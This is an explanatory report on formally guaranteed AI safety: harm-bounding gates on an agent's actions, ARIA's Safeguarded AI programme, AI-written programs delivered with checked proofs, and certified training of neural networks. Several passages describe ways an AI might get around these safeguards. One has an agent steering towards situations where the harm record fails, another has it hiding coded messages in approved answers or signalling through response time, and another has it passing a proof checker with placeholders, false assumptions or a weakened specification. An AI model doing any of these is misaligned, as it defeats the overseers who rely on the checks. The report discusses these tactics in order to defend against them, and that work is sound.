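If the weights are right, the blocked action had a 95 percent chance of being within the limit. The worst-case gate would block about 263 such actions for every power cut it prevented (1 divided by 0.0038). That could be far too many if each action saves a lot of money and power cuts are short.

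But the average can hide a risk that builds up. If the AI switches off the same line 100 times, the same model will be right every time. If that is the fast-heating model, each switch-off has a 3 percent chance of causing a power cut, and the chance of at least one power cut is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

Suppose the engineers measure the line and get a result that is ten times as likely under slow or moderate heating as under fast heating. The weight of the fast-heating model drops from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. A strict worst-case gate will still block the action because the fast-heating model remains on the list. The designer therefore has to decide how implausible a model must be before the gate can exclude it, and no proof can determine that threshold.

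*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule for limiting harm when there are several theories about the world and nobody knows which one is right. If one of the theories is right and all are equally plausible, the true probability of harm can be no higher than the highest estimate among them. When some theories are more plausible than others, the rule is to multiply each theory's plausibility weight by the probability of harm it predicts, pick the theory with the largest product, and use that theory's probability of harm as the limit.

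In the grid example, the largest product is 0.18 percent, for moderate heating, so the estimated risk is 0.4 percent and the gate approves the action. If the fast-heating model had a weight of 7 percent and the moderate-heating model had 43 percent, the largest product would be 0.21 percent, for fast heating. The estimated risk would then rise to 3 percent, and the gate would block the action.

With a weight of 5 percent, the rule would still be badly wrong if the line did heat up fast. Bengio and colleagues prove that such errors eventually stop, because with enough independent observations from the same source, the theory that the rule picks will predict at least as much harm as the true one. The proof assumes that the true theory was on the list from the beginning, and it doesn't give the number of observations needed. For observations that aren't independent, they derive limits that hold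 only with a certain probability, and raising that probability generally makes the limits looser.

### Scientist AI and provably compliant machines

These harm limits are part of Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would form theories about the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could guard an AI that takes actions. Because it isn't an agent, it has no plans that it could advance by approving or blocking an action.

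Its world model would consist of many learned theories instead of a single handwritten one. Calculating the exact weight of every theory is usually impossible, so neural networks would learn to sample theories roughly in proportion to their plausibility. Dalrymple and colleagues place this kind of model at level 2 of their scale for world models, or level 4 if the theories pass further checks.

The developer wouldn't have to define harm formally, because the system would learn about it from data. Bengio and colleagues leave the construction of that data to future work. They also describe how an agent might get around the guard. If the record of harm is unreliable in some rare situations, the agent could steer towards one of them, so that harm occurs but the record shows none.

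Tegmark and Omohundro start from hardware, arguing that a proof about software is worth little if an attacker can tamper with the chip that runs it, as researchers have done with some formally verified systems. Their remedy, as Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, is to build simple sensors, memory devices and processors with proofs, based on physics, that they meet their specifications and will reveal tampering. Engineers would then combine these parts into larger machines, using the proofs for the parts to build a proof for each machine.

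Many of the specifications in this approach are narrow. For example, one might require that a chip work only in a certain place or until a certain date, or that a DNA synthesiser be unable to make certain pathogens. Such machines require much less knowledge of the world than a Scientist AI would, but each protects against only one kind of misuse.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such a gate began at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. Dalrymple published the first thesis of its Safeguarded AI programme in February 2024. ARIA committed £59 million, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

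Dalrymple planned to adapt some leading AI models to help experts write world models and specifications, others to search for proofs, and another to become a controller that was easy to verify. The programme would then test this "gatekeeper" in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

He also hoped to change how countries and companies compete. If they came to believe that guarded AI could make the world safe within 15 years, while producing more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI, they might find it rational to agree to use advanced AI only if it is guarded in this way.

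In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme just before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that recent models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary skills without a specialised team, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have succeeded.

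ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems such as grids and supply chains, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page. The programme had meant to show a safer way of deploying AI than an open chat service. That plan depended on the possibility that developers would keep high-risk models from general release, and ARIA says events have ruled this out.

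Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for machine learning into tools for formal modelling and proof. She also thinks international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow is now less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, where its main product will be verified software.

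Parts of the original design remain. Ammann still wants monitors that compare observations with the world model, and possible later applications include a certified combination of a main controller, a monitor and a backup. The tools are also meant to help people audit specifications and assumptions, since errors in these would undermine even a perfect proof. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on the theory of world models, proof certificates and the verification of neural networks. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

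### What the gate costs

A gate doesn't change the AI behind it, so it need not raise that AI's training loss. Instead, it makes the system more expensive to run, requires human labour and narrows the range of tasks the system can do.

A runtime shield reduces the value an AI system delivers when a less capable backup controller takes over from the main AI. If the backup is in charge for a share f of the time and delivers a share b of the value the main AI would have delivered, the loss is f × (1 − b). A backup that runs 10 percent of the time and is 60 percent as good therefore reduces the value by 4 percent. An evaluator would also have to count the time spent waiting for proofs and the effort of writing the world model. Using the shield during training can save some computation, because the AI doesn't spend time exploring actions that the verifier would reject.

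The figures for the economic price in Dalrymple's thesis are planning assumptions. In one chart, he assumed that after a successful programme, guarded AI would earn 20 percent as much as unconstrained AI for ten years. In a more detailed calculation, he used 16.9 percent and assumed that the restriction would end after the ten years. At his discount rate of 5.33 percent a year, 59.5 percent of the present value of all future earnings comes after year ten. Guarded AI would keep all of that, plus 16.9 percent of the other 40.5 percent, for a total of about 66 percent, most of which depends on the restriction being temporary.

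ARIA has since dropped the work most likely to replace these assumptions with measurements. The machine-learning teams were supposed to train a controller with proven safety limits and show, in simulation, that it performed better than controllers without such limits. The second round of applications would have tested guarded AI on real physical systems.

The first-round projects are continuing, and one illustrates the labour involved. To find uses for guarded AI in pharmaceutical supply chains, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models. ARIA's summary of the project doesn't compare the performance of guarded and unguarded planning.

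Dalrymple and colleagues expect the work to prove worthwhile over time. Testing has to start again with each new AI model, but a company could reuse a world model and a specification. This is plausible for a power grid, whose physics doesn't change when a company switches to a better AI. It is less plausible where the AI affects its surroundings, for example by changing how its competitors behave.

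### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Critics doubt that this approach can work outside software. Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that any proof about an AI in the physical world will concern a simplified and uncertain model of that world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that the lander would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software from working.

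Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model can be true without being exact. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" is correct whether the temperature peaks at 20 or 49. If a world model includes everything that might really happen, a proof that covers the whole model also covers the real world, even if the model includes some things that can't happen. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation. The model can also use a range in place of an exact measurement, which answers Dickson's objection that nobody can measure the starting state of a complex system in enough detail.

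The dispute is therefore largely about how many useful actions the gate would have to refuse. Widening the ranges makes a world model more likely to be true, but it also forces the gate to refuse more actions, and a model that allowed for every possibility would make it refuse them all. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI paper took shape, thinks useful world models of this kind are out of reach. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called the idea that such models could be both sound and informative "risible", and described the whole agenda as "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it. He supports monitoring an AI for anomalies but says monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were believable. That last argument is weak, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring is meant to catch errors in that model.

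Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that today's learned world models predict well but usually leave out the assumptions, limits on uncertainty and causal links that a safety case needs. For instance, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer needs to know how much less safe a particular car becomes when visibility drops, and whether it is still within the conditions it was approved for.

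Some of the disagreement comes from the word "guaranteed". Dickson thinks the advocates are promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can include probabilities of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows. But setting an upper limit of 1 percent on the probability of harm still requires a sound world model, so this reply doesn't answer Dickson's main objection.

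Dickson also argues that nobody can specify harm precisely enough. He thinks that proving a DNA synthesiser makes nothing harmful would require simulating whole human bodies. Ammann proposes a simpler test of whether any protein from a virus could help it enter a human cell, which would mean modelling pairs of proteins on a tiny patch of cell membrane. She acknowledges that the test would also block some helpful gene therapies. In another comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark always meant a biosafety board, not a machine, to work out which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser can't make anything else. This is much easier to prove, but researchers would need the board's approval for every new sequence.

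A buyer would also need to know that their machine is the one the proof covers, and not one with a hidden fault or back door. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods to tie a certificate to a particular system, and accepts that the hardware must be trustworthy too. Dickson expects this to require continuous physical inspection.

AI could reduce all this work, but Dickson expects it to help much more with finding proofs than with modelling the world or defining harm. He fears that by the time AI could do those too, it would already be too dangerous. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and point out gaps in specifications well before then, with people auditing the results. ARIA's experience supports her view on the speed of progress. Its move to cybersecurity also fits Dickson's distinction, since software's behaviour is much easier to describe exactly than a grid's. However, ARIA's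 stated reasons for the move are urgency and faster feedback.

Even with a correct proof, a very capable AI might hide something, such as a coded message, in an approved answer. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter pointed out that the AI might still signal through its response time. Few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer, so Ammann would also allow a looser rule that limits how much information the AI's choice of answer can carry.

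Ammann doesn't consider the approach suitable for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as grids and supply chains, and argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates use these closed systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but say it is needed because of the dangers of general-purpose AI. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if people used powerful AI only for tasks with proofs of correctness and uniqueness.

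## Having the AI deliver work with a proof attached

A designer can also check what an AI produces instead of what it does. The AI can use any method to write a program, design a chip or prove a theorem, but the customer accepts the result only if it comes with a formal proof that a proof checker confirms. The proof doesn't require a model of roads, weather or people, because a program's behaviour follows from its text and the rules of the machine that runs it.

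The computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed this idea in 1996 for small programs that outsiders wanted to run inside an operating system. It became known as proof-carrying code. The outsider attached a proof that the program obeyed the system's safety rules, such as never touching memory outside its own area. The system checked the proof once, at installation, and then ran the program at full speed without monitoring it. The check didn't depend on who had written the program or why, so the same arrangement suits an AI that nobody understands.

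### From a request to a checked proof

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers.

1. **Informal intent.** The customer wants the numbers in ascending order.
2. **Formal specification.** Someone turns the request into exact conditions. No number in the output may be larger than the one after it, and every value must occur as often in the output as in the input.
3. **Program.** The AI writes one. If the list is empty, the program returns it. Otherwise it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and inserts the number it set aside just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none.
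4. **Proof.** An empty list meets both conditions. Now suppose the program correctly sorts every list of k numbers, and give it k + 1. The rest of the list comes back in order, with nothing lost or added. The insertion adds the remaining number once, after only smaller numbers and before only numbers at least as large. The longer list therefore meets both conditions too, and so does every list.
5. **Check.** The proof checker confirms the formal version of this argument.

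A machine can check that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what the customer wanted. Suppose the customer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, and the proof takes about one line. Stricter specifications can still let wrong answers through. For example, one that also requires every number in the input to appear in the output would accept [1, 3] for the input [3, 1, 3].

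| Specification | An output that meets it |
|---|---|
| The numbers are in order | [ ] |
| In order, and as many numbers as in the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, as many numbers, and the same values appear | [1, 1, 3] |
| In order, and each value occurs as often as in the input | [1, 3, 3], and no other |

Even the last specification leaves out speed. A program that tried every ordering until it found the right one would meet it, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings.

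### What a proof cost before AI

The best-known figures come from seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and processor. Klein and colleagues proved that its code did what its specification required, and reported the work in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, and the team estimated that proving a similar kernel would take about six person-years.

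The finished kernel ran about as fast as comparable unverified ones. The price was almost entirely labour, from a small pool of specialists.

The American defence research agency DARPA tested such software in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. Its teams rebuilt the software of a small drone and of Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, partly on top of seL4. Professional attackers then had six weeks to try to take over the helicopter. They started with access to a less important part of its software, but couldn't break out of that part and interfere with the flight. HACMS kept the labour manageable by leaving much of the software unverified and using the kernel to isolate those parts from the flight controls.

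### Short programs in 2025

Max Tegmark, whose plan for provably compliant machines appeared in the previous section, also helped measure how well AI could take over this work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof together. They call this task "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes a program from an informal description, with no proof.

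The specifications were in three languages. Dafny and the Rust-based Verus use an automatic solver for much of the reasoning, while Lean users build the proof in steps that a small kernel checks. Models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
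| Verus | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

These differences don't show that one language is inherently that much harder than another. Verus programs have to handle details of real machines, such as integer overflow, which Dafny avoids because its integers have no size limit. The models had also been trained on Lean mostly for mathematics. A person writing a Lean proof can see what remains to be proved after every step, whereas the models received this information only five times per task.

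The models wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs. Longer solutions failed more often, and most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, so we can infer little from the success rates about large systems. But progress was fast. On an older test, in which models add proofs to existing Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent a little over a year later.

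### Real software and hardware in 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem went well beyond short exercises. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years.

Anthropic got its specifications from existing tests. A fuzz test runs a program on vast numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes, so it defines what counts as a failure. Claude had to prove that no input could cause a failure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries and every input under 64 megabytes, with the programs running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.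 Within those limits, the program always exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

The attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

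The report puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, including about 600,000 for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per machine instruction. seL4's proof took 23 lines per line of C, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions. The comparison is rough, because seL4's proof established much more than the absence of crashes, but it suggests that AI has made proofs far easier to write without making them short. The proofs are too long for people to read, but people don't need to read them if the proof checker is sound.

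Harmonic's *Aristotle*, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean, works on both software written in C and chip designs written in Verilog. A fixed compiler with no AI in it translates the code into Lean. The AI then proposes one proof step at a time and tries another approach whenever Lean rejects a step. For each property, the engineer gets one of three results: proved, with a list of assumptions; refuted, with an input that triggers the fault; or unresolved.

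Engineers at DIII-D, a fusion research facility in San Diego, used Aristotle on chip code already running in one of their instruments. According to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026), it found several rare errors that might have taken days to find by hand. In another exercise, Aristotle took four hours to recreate one of the facility's programs in C from a research paper and a 254-word prompt, produce a Verilog version for faster hardware, and prove that the two gave bit-for-bit identical results.

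Other teams combine existing tools and libraries. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translate production cryptography from Rust into Lean, take the specifications from existing mathematical libraries, and have the AI provers Aristotle and Aleph write the proofs. Cryptography suits this approach because mathematicians have already defined what the code should compute.

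Pure mathematics suits this approach even better. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the claim fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can confirm in minutes that the Lean statement expresses this, and the checker can verify the proof.

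### What a checked proof leaves to trust

A proof about a program may apply only to a simplified copy of it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He had an AI rewrite a software package in Lean and look for faults, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run doesn't establish that the package is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own formal model and specification. If the AI left something out when it rewrote the code, the package could still be faulty even if the Lean version were flawless.

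Amazon's access-control language, Cedar, had a similar gap by design. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how its developers verified a reference version and ran a separate Rust version in production. They tested whether the two versions agreed but did not prove it. The original seL4 proof covered the actual C code, though it assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

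The newest projects close more of this gap by proving properties of the machine code itself, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the family of processors in most servers. AI models guided by experts helped write the proof. Leip notes that x86 is much harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V but far more widely used. The difference matters to anyone relying on Anthropic's proofs, which don't cover the same library compiled for x86 because the instructions are different.

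In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean many different things by the term and verified systems can still have bugs. A buyer would do better to ask which property the proof covers, whether it applies to the code that will run, and what assumptions it relies on.

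The AI may also try to get past the checker without a valid proof. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, and Dafny and Verus let a programmer assume a false statement, from which anything can be proved. A model could also replace the specification with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues screened for such tricks and kept the models from editing the specifications. Any customer who relies on a proof to accept work needs to do the same.

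### Models trained to prove their own answers

The same approach can work for single answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train a model to prove to a fixed checking program that each of its answers is correct. The proof may be interactive, meaning that the model and the checker exchange several messages. A suitable checker almost never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the question and whatever the model sends. Training affects only how often the model can prove its correct answers.

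The test case was the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, the model should answer 6 and supply two more numbers, −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 48 and 18, and that 48 × (−1) + 18 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 must also divide that sum, so no number larger than 6 can divide both. If the model had answered 3, it could not have supplied a valid pair, because 48x + 18y is a multiple of 6 for all whole numbers x and y.

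An ordinary small language model learned to give the right answer almost every time, but without proof. After training on examples of successful proofs, it proved its answer for about 60 percent of inputs. When the examples also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation, the figure rose above 95 percent. A user of the weaker version would have had to discard a large share of correct answers because they lacked a valid proof.

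This guarantee is stronger than a high average score because it applies to the particular answer the user receives. But the designer needs a checking procedure for each kind of question. Such a procedure exists for common divisors but not for whether a meeting summary is fair.

### The gap between intent and specification

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions and judged that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent had been badly translated from another language. Where a specification was weak, the models sometimes supplied a trivial program that met it, like the one that returns an empty list. The models did exactly what the specification required, so this is not cheating.

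In one of their tasks, the model must write code that adds items to and removes them from a heap, a way of storing items so that the smallest can be found quickly. It must also prove that removing everything produces a sorted list. On its own, that condition has the same flaw as the first sorting specification, because a heap that loses every item produces an empty list, which counts as sorted.

Aristotle lets engineers describe a property in plain English, then writes it as a theorem. Harmonic's example is "The response is never longer than the request", which refers to Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read the memory of many web servers. Attackers sent a short message, claimed that it was long, and got back whatever was next to it in memory. The property rules out that attack, but a server could satisfy it and still reply with the right number of characters from another user's data.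 A stricter property would require the response to repeat the message exactly. Lean can't determine what the server is for, so an engineer has to think about that to notice the difference.

Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls the missing step "intent formalization". In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), he checks this step by testing a specification against examples of correct behaviour. The specification should accept the right output for each example and reject altered ones. For sorting, an example might pair the input [3, 1, 3] with the output [1, 3, 3]. A specification that requires only that the output be in order accepts the right output, but it is too weak and fails the test because it also accepts the empty list.

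Lahiri, Naik and colleagues describe a system in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) that shows the user small test cases, and the user picks the ones that match what they want. A user who can't read formal logic can still decide whether [3, 1, 3] should become [1, 3, 3] or [1, 3].

Both methods share some of the weakness of testing, because they check the specification only on examples that a person or system thought to try. They still improve on testing the program itself, because a specification is usually much shorter than the code, and once it is right, the proof shows that the program meets it on every input. The methods work less well for requirements that no short example can show, such as never leaking a password over months of use.

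### What it costs in capability

This design, like a gate on actions, leaves the AI itself unchanged, so it reduces capability little on tasks that someone can specify. Code delivered with a proof need not be slower either. Aristotle made parts of LibTomMath, a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers, 31 to 38 percent faster and proved that the new code meets the same specification as the old. Programmers often avoid aggressive optimizations for fear of introducing bugs, and a proof removes much of that worry.

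The main loss is work the AI could have delivered but couldn't prove correct. With the best single model of 2025, a customer who insisted on proofs would have received nothing for about a third of the Dafny tasks and four fifths of the Lean tasks. Results from 2026 suggest this loss has shrunk a great deal, but Anthropic and Harmonic chose their own projects and properties, so their successes don't establish a new success rate.

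Proofs also take computing time, and the AI has to redo part of the proof when requirements change. Nobody knows what this computing time will cost in the long run. Fonseca observes that subsidised AI prices make this an ideal time for such experiments, and expects cheaper, more limited kinds of verification to become attractive again if prices rise.

However, a proof can also replace hours of human review. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports on a large project in which one person directed many AI systems and had every mathematical claim machine-checked. It concludes that verification is no longer an overhead, because without it AI writes more than anyone can safely use. But that person was a specialist in formal methods, and the paper doesn't claim that others would get the same result.

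The design helps only with work that someone can specify. An AI can prove that an online shop never charges a card twice, but not that customers will find it easy to use. The limit also applies to AI systems themselves. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. The project follows the programme's maxim that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". A proof could show that this software never mixes up two customers' queries and that its optimisations leave the model's calculations unchanged, but it would not show that the model's answers are true or harmless.

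## Training networks whose behaviour can be proved

When an AI delivers a program with a proof, nobody has to examine the network that wrote it. A designer can also try to prove something about the network itself. The network's calculations are fixed once training ends, so a verifier can reason mathematically about its outputs, but this usually succeeds only if the developer trained the network with the proof in mind.

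### Proving a property for every input in a region

Most of this research concerns image classifiers and a property called local robustness, which means that small changes to an image never change the label the classifier gives it. CIFAR-10, a common set of test images, consists of small colour photos in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each photo is a list of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. If each number can rise or fall by up to 2, a single photo has up to about 10²¹⁴⁷ variants, too many to test one by one.

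A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. To prove that a cat photo keeps its label, the verifier computes the cat score's smallest lead over each of the other nine scores anywhere in the region. If all nine leads are above zero, every variant keeps the label. Any variant with a negative lead is a counterexample. The verifier may also run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

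The ReLUs make this difficult. Each one is off if its sum is negative and on if it is positive. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find the smallest lead. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a simple solver may have to consider every one.

Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a solver that puts off splitting the problem into cases for as long as possible. They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it in a large group of problems that no known method always solves quickly. One set of test problems described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, turns logic puzzles into networks, so that any input that violates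 the property being checked is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

Some networks can still be verified in practice. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on ACAS Xu, a prototype system of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One property requires that a network not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes per check. The property being checked held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

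### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, used in the earlier example of a single neuron, takes less computation than any other way to bound a network's outputs. It replaces each number with the lowest and highest values it could have, then works through the network layer by layer. To find the highest possible sum, it takes the top of the range for every input with a positive weight and the bottom for every input with a negative weight. A ReLU then turns any negative end of the range into zero.

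The resulting bounds are always valid but can be very loose. Suppose two identical ReLU units receive the same input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network outputs their difference. The true output is always 0. Interval bound propagation gives each unit a range from 0 to 1 and treats the two ranges as independent, even though both units depend on the same x. Its bounds on the difference are therefore 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. Such errors tend to grow with every layer.

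Cutting the input range into pieces tightens the bound, but slowly. With 100 equal pieces, the bound for each piece runs from −0.01 to 0.01. That is feasible for one input, but cutting each of 3,072 inputs just in half would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

Better methods keep track of how each unit depends on the input. For x between 0 and 1, both units output x itself, and x − x is exactly 0. If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, each ReLU may be on or off, so the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines, (x + 1)/2 above and x/2 below. The difference between the units is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2, which is 0.5, so the bound runs from −0.5 to 0.5. If the verifier treats x above zero and x below zero as separate cases, it gets exactly 0 in both. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lines to get the tightest bound and splits cases where the bound is still too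 loose.

### Adding the bound to the training objective

Certified training includes the bounds used to prove a network's behaviour in its training loss. For each training photo, the program calculates an interval for each class that contains every score the network could give it across the whole region around the photo. It then computes the loss from the lowest score in the right class's interval and the highest score in each wrong class's interval.

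Suppose the only two classes are cat and dog. On the original photo, the cat score is 3.5 and the dog score is 2, so the cat leads by 1.5 and the ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^−1.5), or 0.20. Over the whole region, the cat score could be as low as 2 and the dog score as high as 3, so the worst-case lead is −1 and the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e), or 1.31. Training can reduce the worst-case loss by increasing the cat's lead on the photo or by narrowing the intervals.

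Networks trained this way lose accuracy for two reasons. Some of the loss would occur even with perfect bounds. A faint texture may help to tell cats from dogs, but if small changes can erase it, a network that has to withstand those changes can't rely on it. The rest of the loss occurs because the bounds are loose. When the effects of two units cancel out, interval bounds ignore the cancellation and overstate how much the output can change. Training therefore shrinks the units' weights, and the network loses whatever else those units were useful for.

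Surprisingly, networks trained with simple intervals get better results than those trained with tighter bounds, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes training harder.

The leading methods combine intervals with adversarial training, in which the program searches for a damaging variant of each photo and trains the network on it. The search may miss the worst variant, so the adversarial loss can underestimate the worst-case loss, while the interval loss can only overestimate it. Developers use a weighted average of the two losses. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight on the interval loss from 5 percent towards 0.05 percent, ordinary accuracy rose. Certified accuracy, the share of test photos that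 the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust, rose at first and then fell sharply.

### The cost on CIFAR-10

The table compares networks trained with and without intervals. A change of 8 steps out of 255 is about 3 percent of the brightness range.

| Largest change | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 255 | Adversarial only (Melis and colleagues) | 88.7% | About 0% |
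| 2 of 255 | Certified (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| 2 of 255 | Certified (Ladner and colleagues) | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 of 255 | Adversarial only (Melis and colleagues) | 73.6% | About 0% |
| 8 of 255 | Certified (Melis and colleagues) | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| 8 of 255 | Certified (Ladner and colleagues) | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The adversarially trained networks withstand most attacks at the smaller size, but the verifier can't prove that they are robust. Melis and colleagues gave it 1,000 seconds per photo, and it failed on all ten.

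Networks certified against the larger perturbations make roughly nine times as many mistakes on ordinary photos as unrestricted networks, which have scored above 95 percent on CIFAR-10 for years. Part of that gap reflects differences in network size and design. Melis and colleagues used the same seven-layer design for certified and adversarial training, and certified training gave lower ordinary accuracy, by 9.5 percentage points for the smaller perturbations and 19.9 for the larger. These figures probably understate the full loss of accuracy from certified training, because adversarial training itself usually lowers ordinary accuracy.

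Published results may also be too favourable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers in this field commonly choose training settings using the same photos on which they report their scores. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using separate photos, the results were worse. They also found that progress at the larger size has stalled. With careful tuning, plain interval training, the oldest method they tested, certifies 35.4 percent of photos, almost as many as the newest methods.

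Certified accuracy also depends on how much time the verifier has. Ladner and colleagues describe a wider network with 85.4 percent ordinary accuracy at the smaller size but only 60.3 percent certified accuracy. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on 14 percent of the photos, and the network may well be robust on some of those.

### How large a network a verifier can handle

The networks in the 2026 competition had between 100 and 138 million weights. The largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, was not the hardest to verify. The winning verifier proved all 18 of its properties, but some of them allowed changes to only one or a few pixels.

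Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are much harder to verify because they multiply activations by one another. The transformers in the competition's image-classification test had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights and labelled about 60 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photos correctly. The winner proved only 123 of 200 properties, even though each pixel value could change by at most 1 step in 255. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. However, the test's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty program that always answered "proved" would also have scored close to 200.

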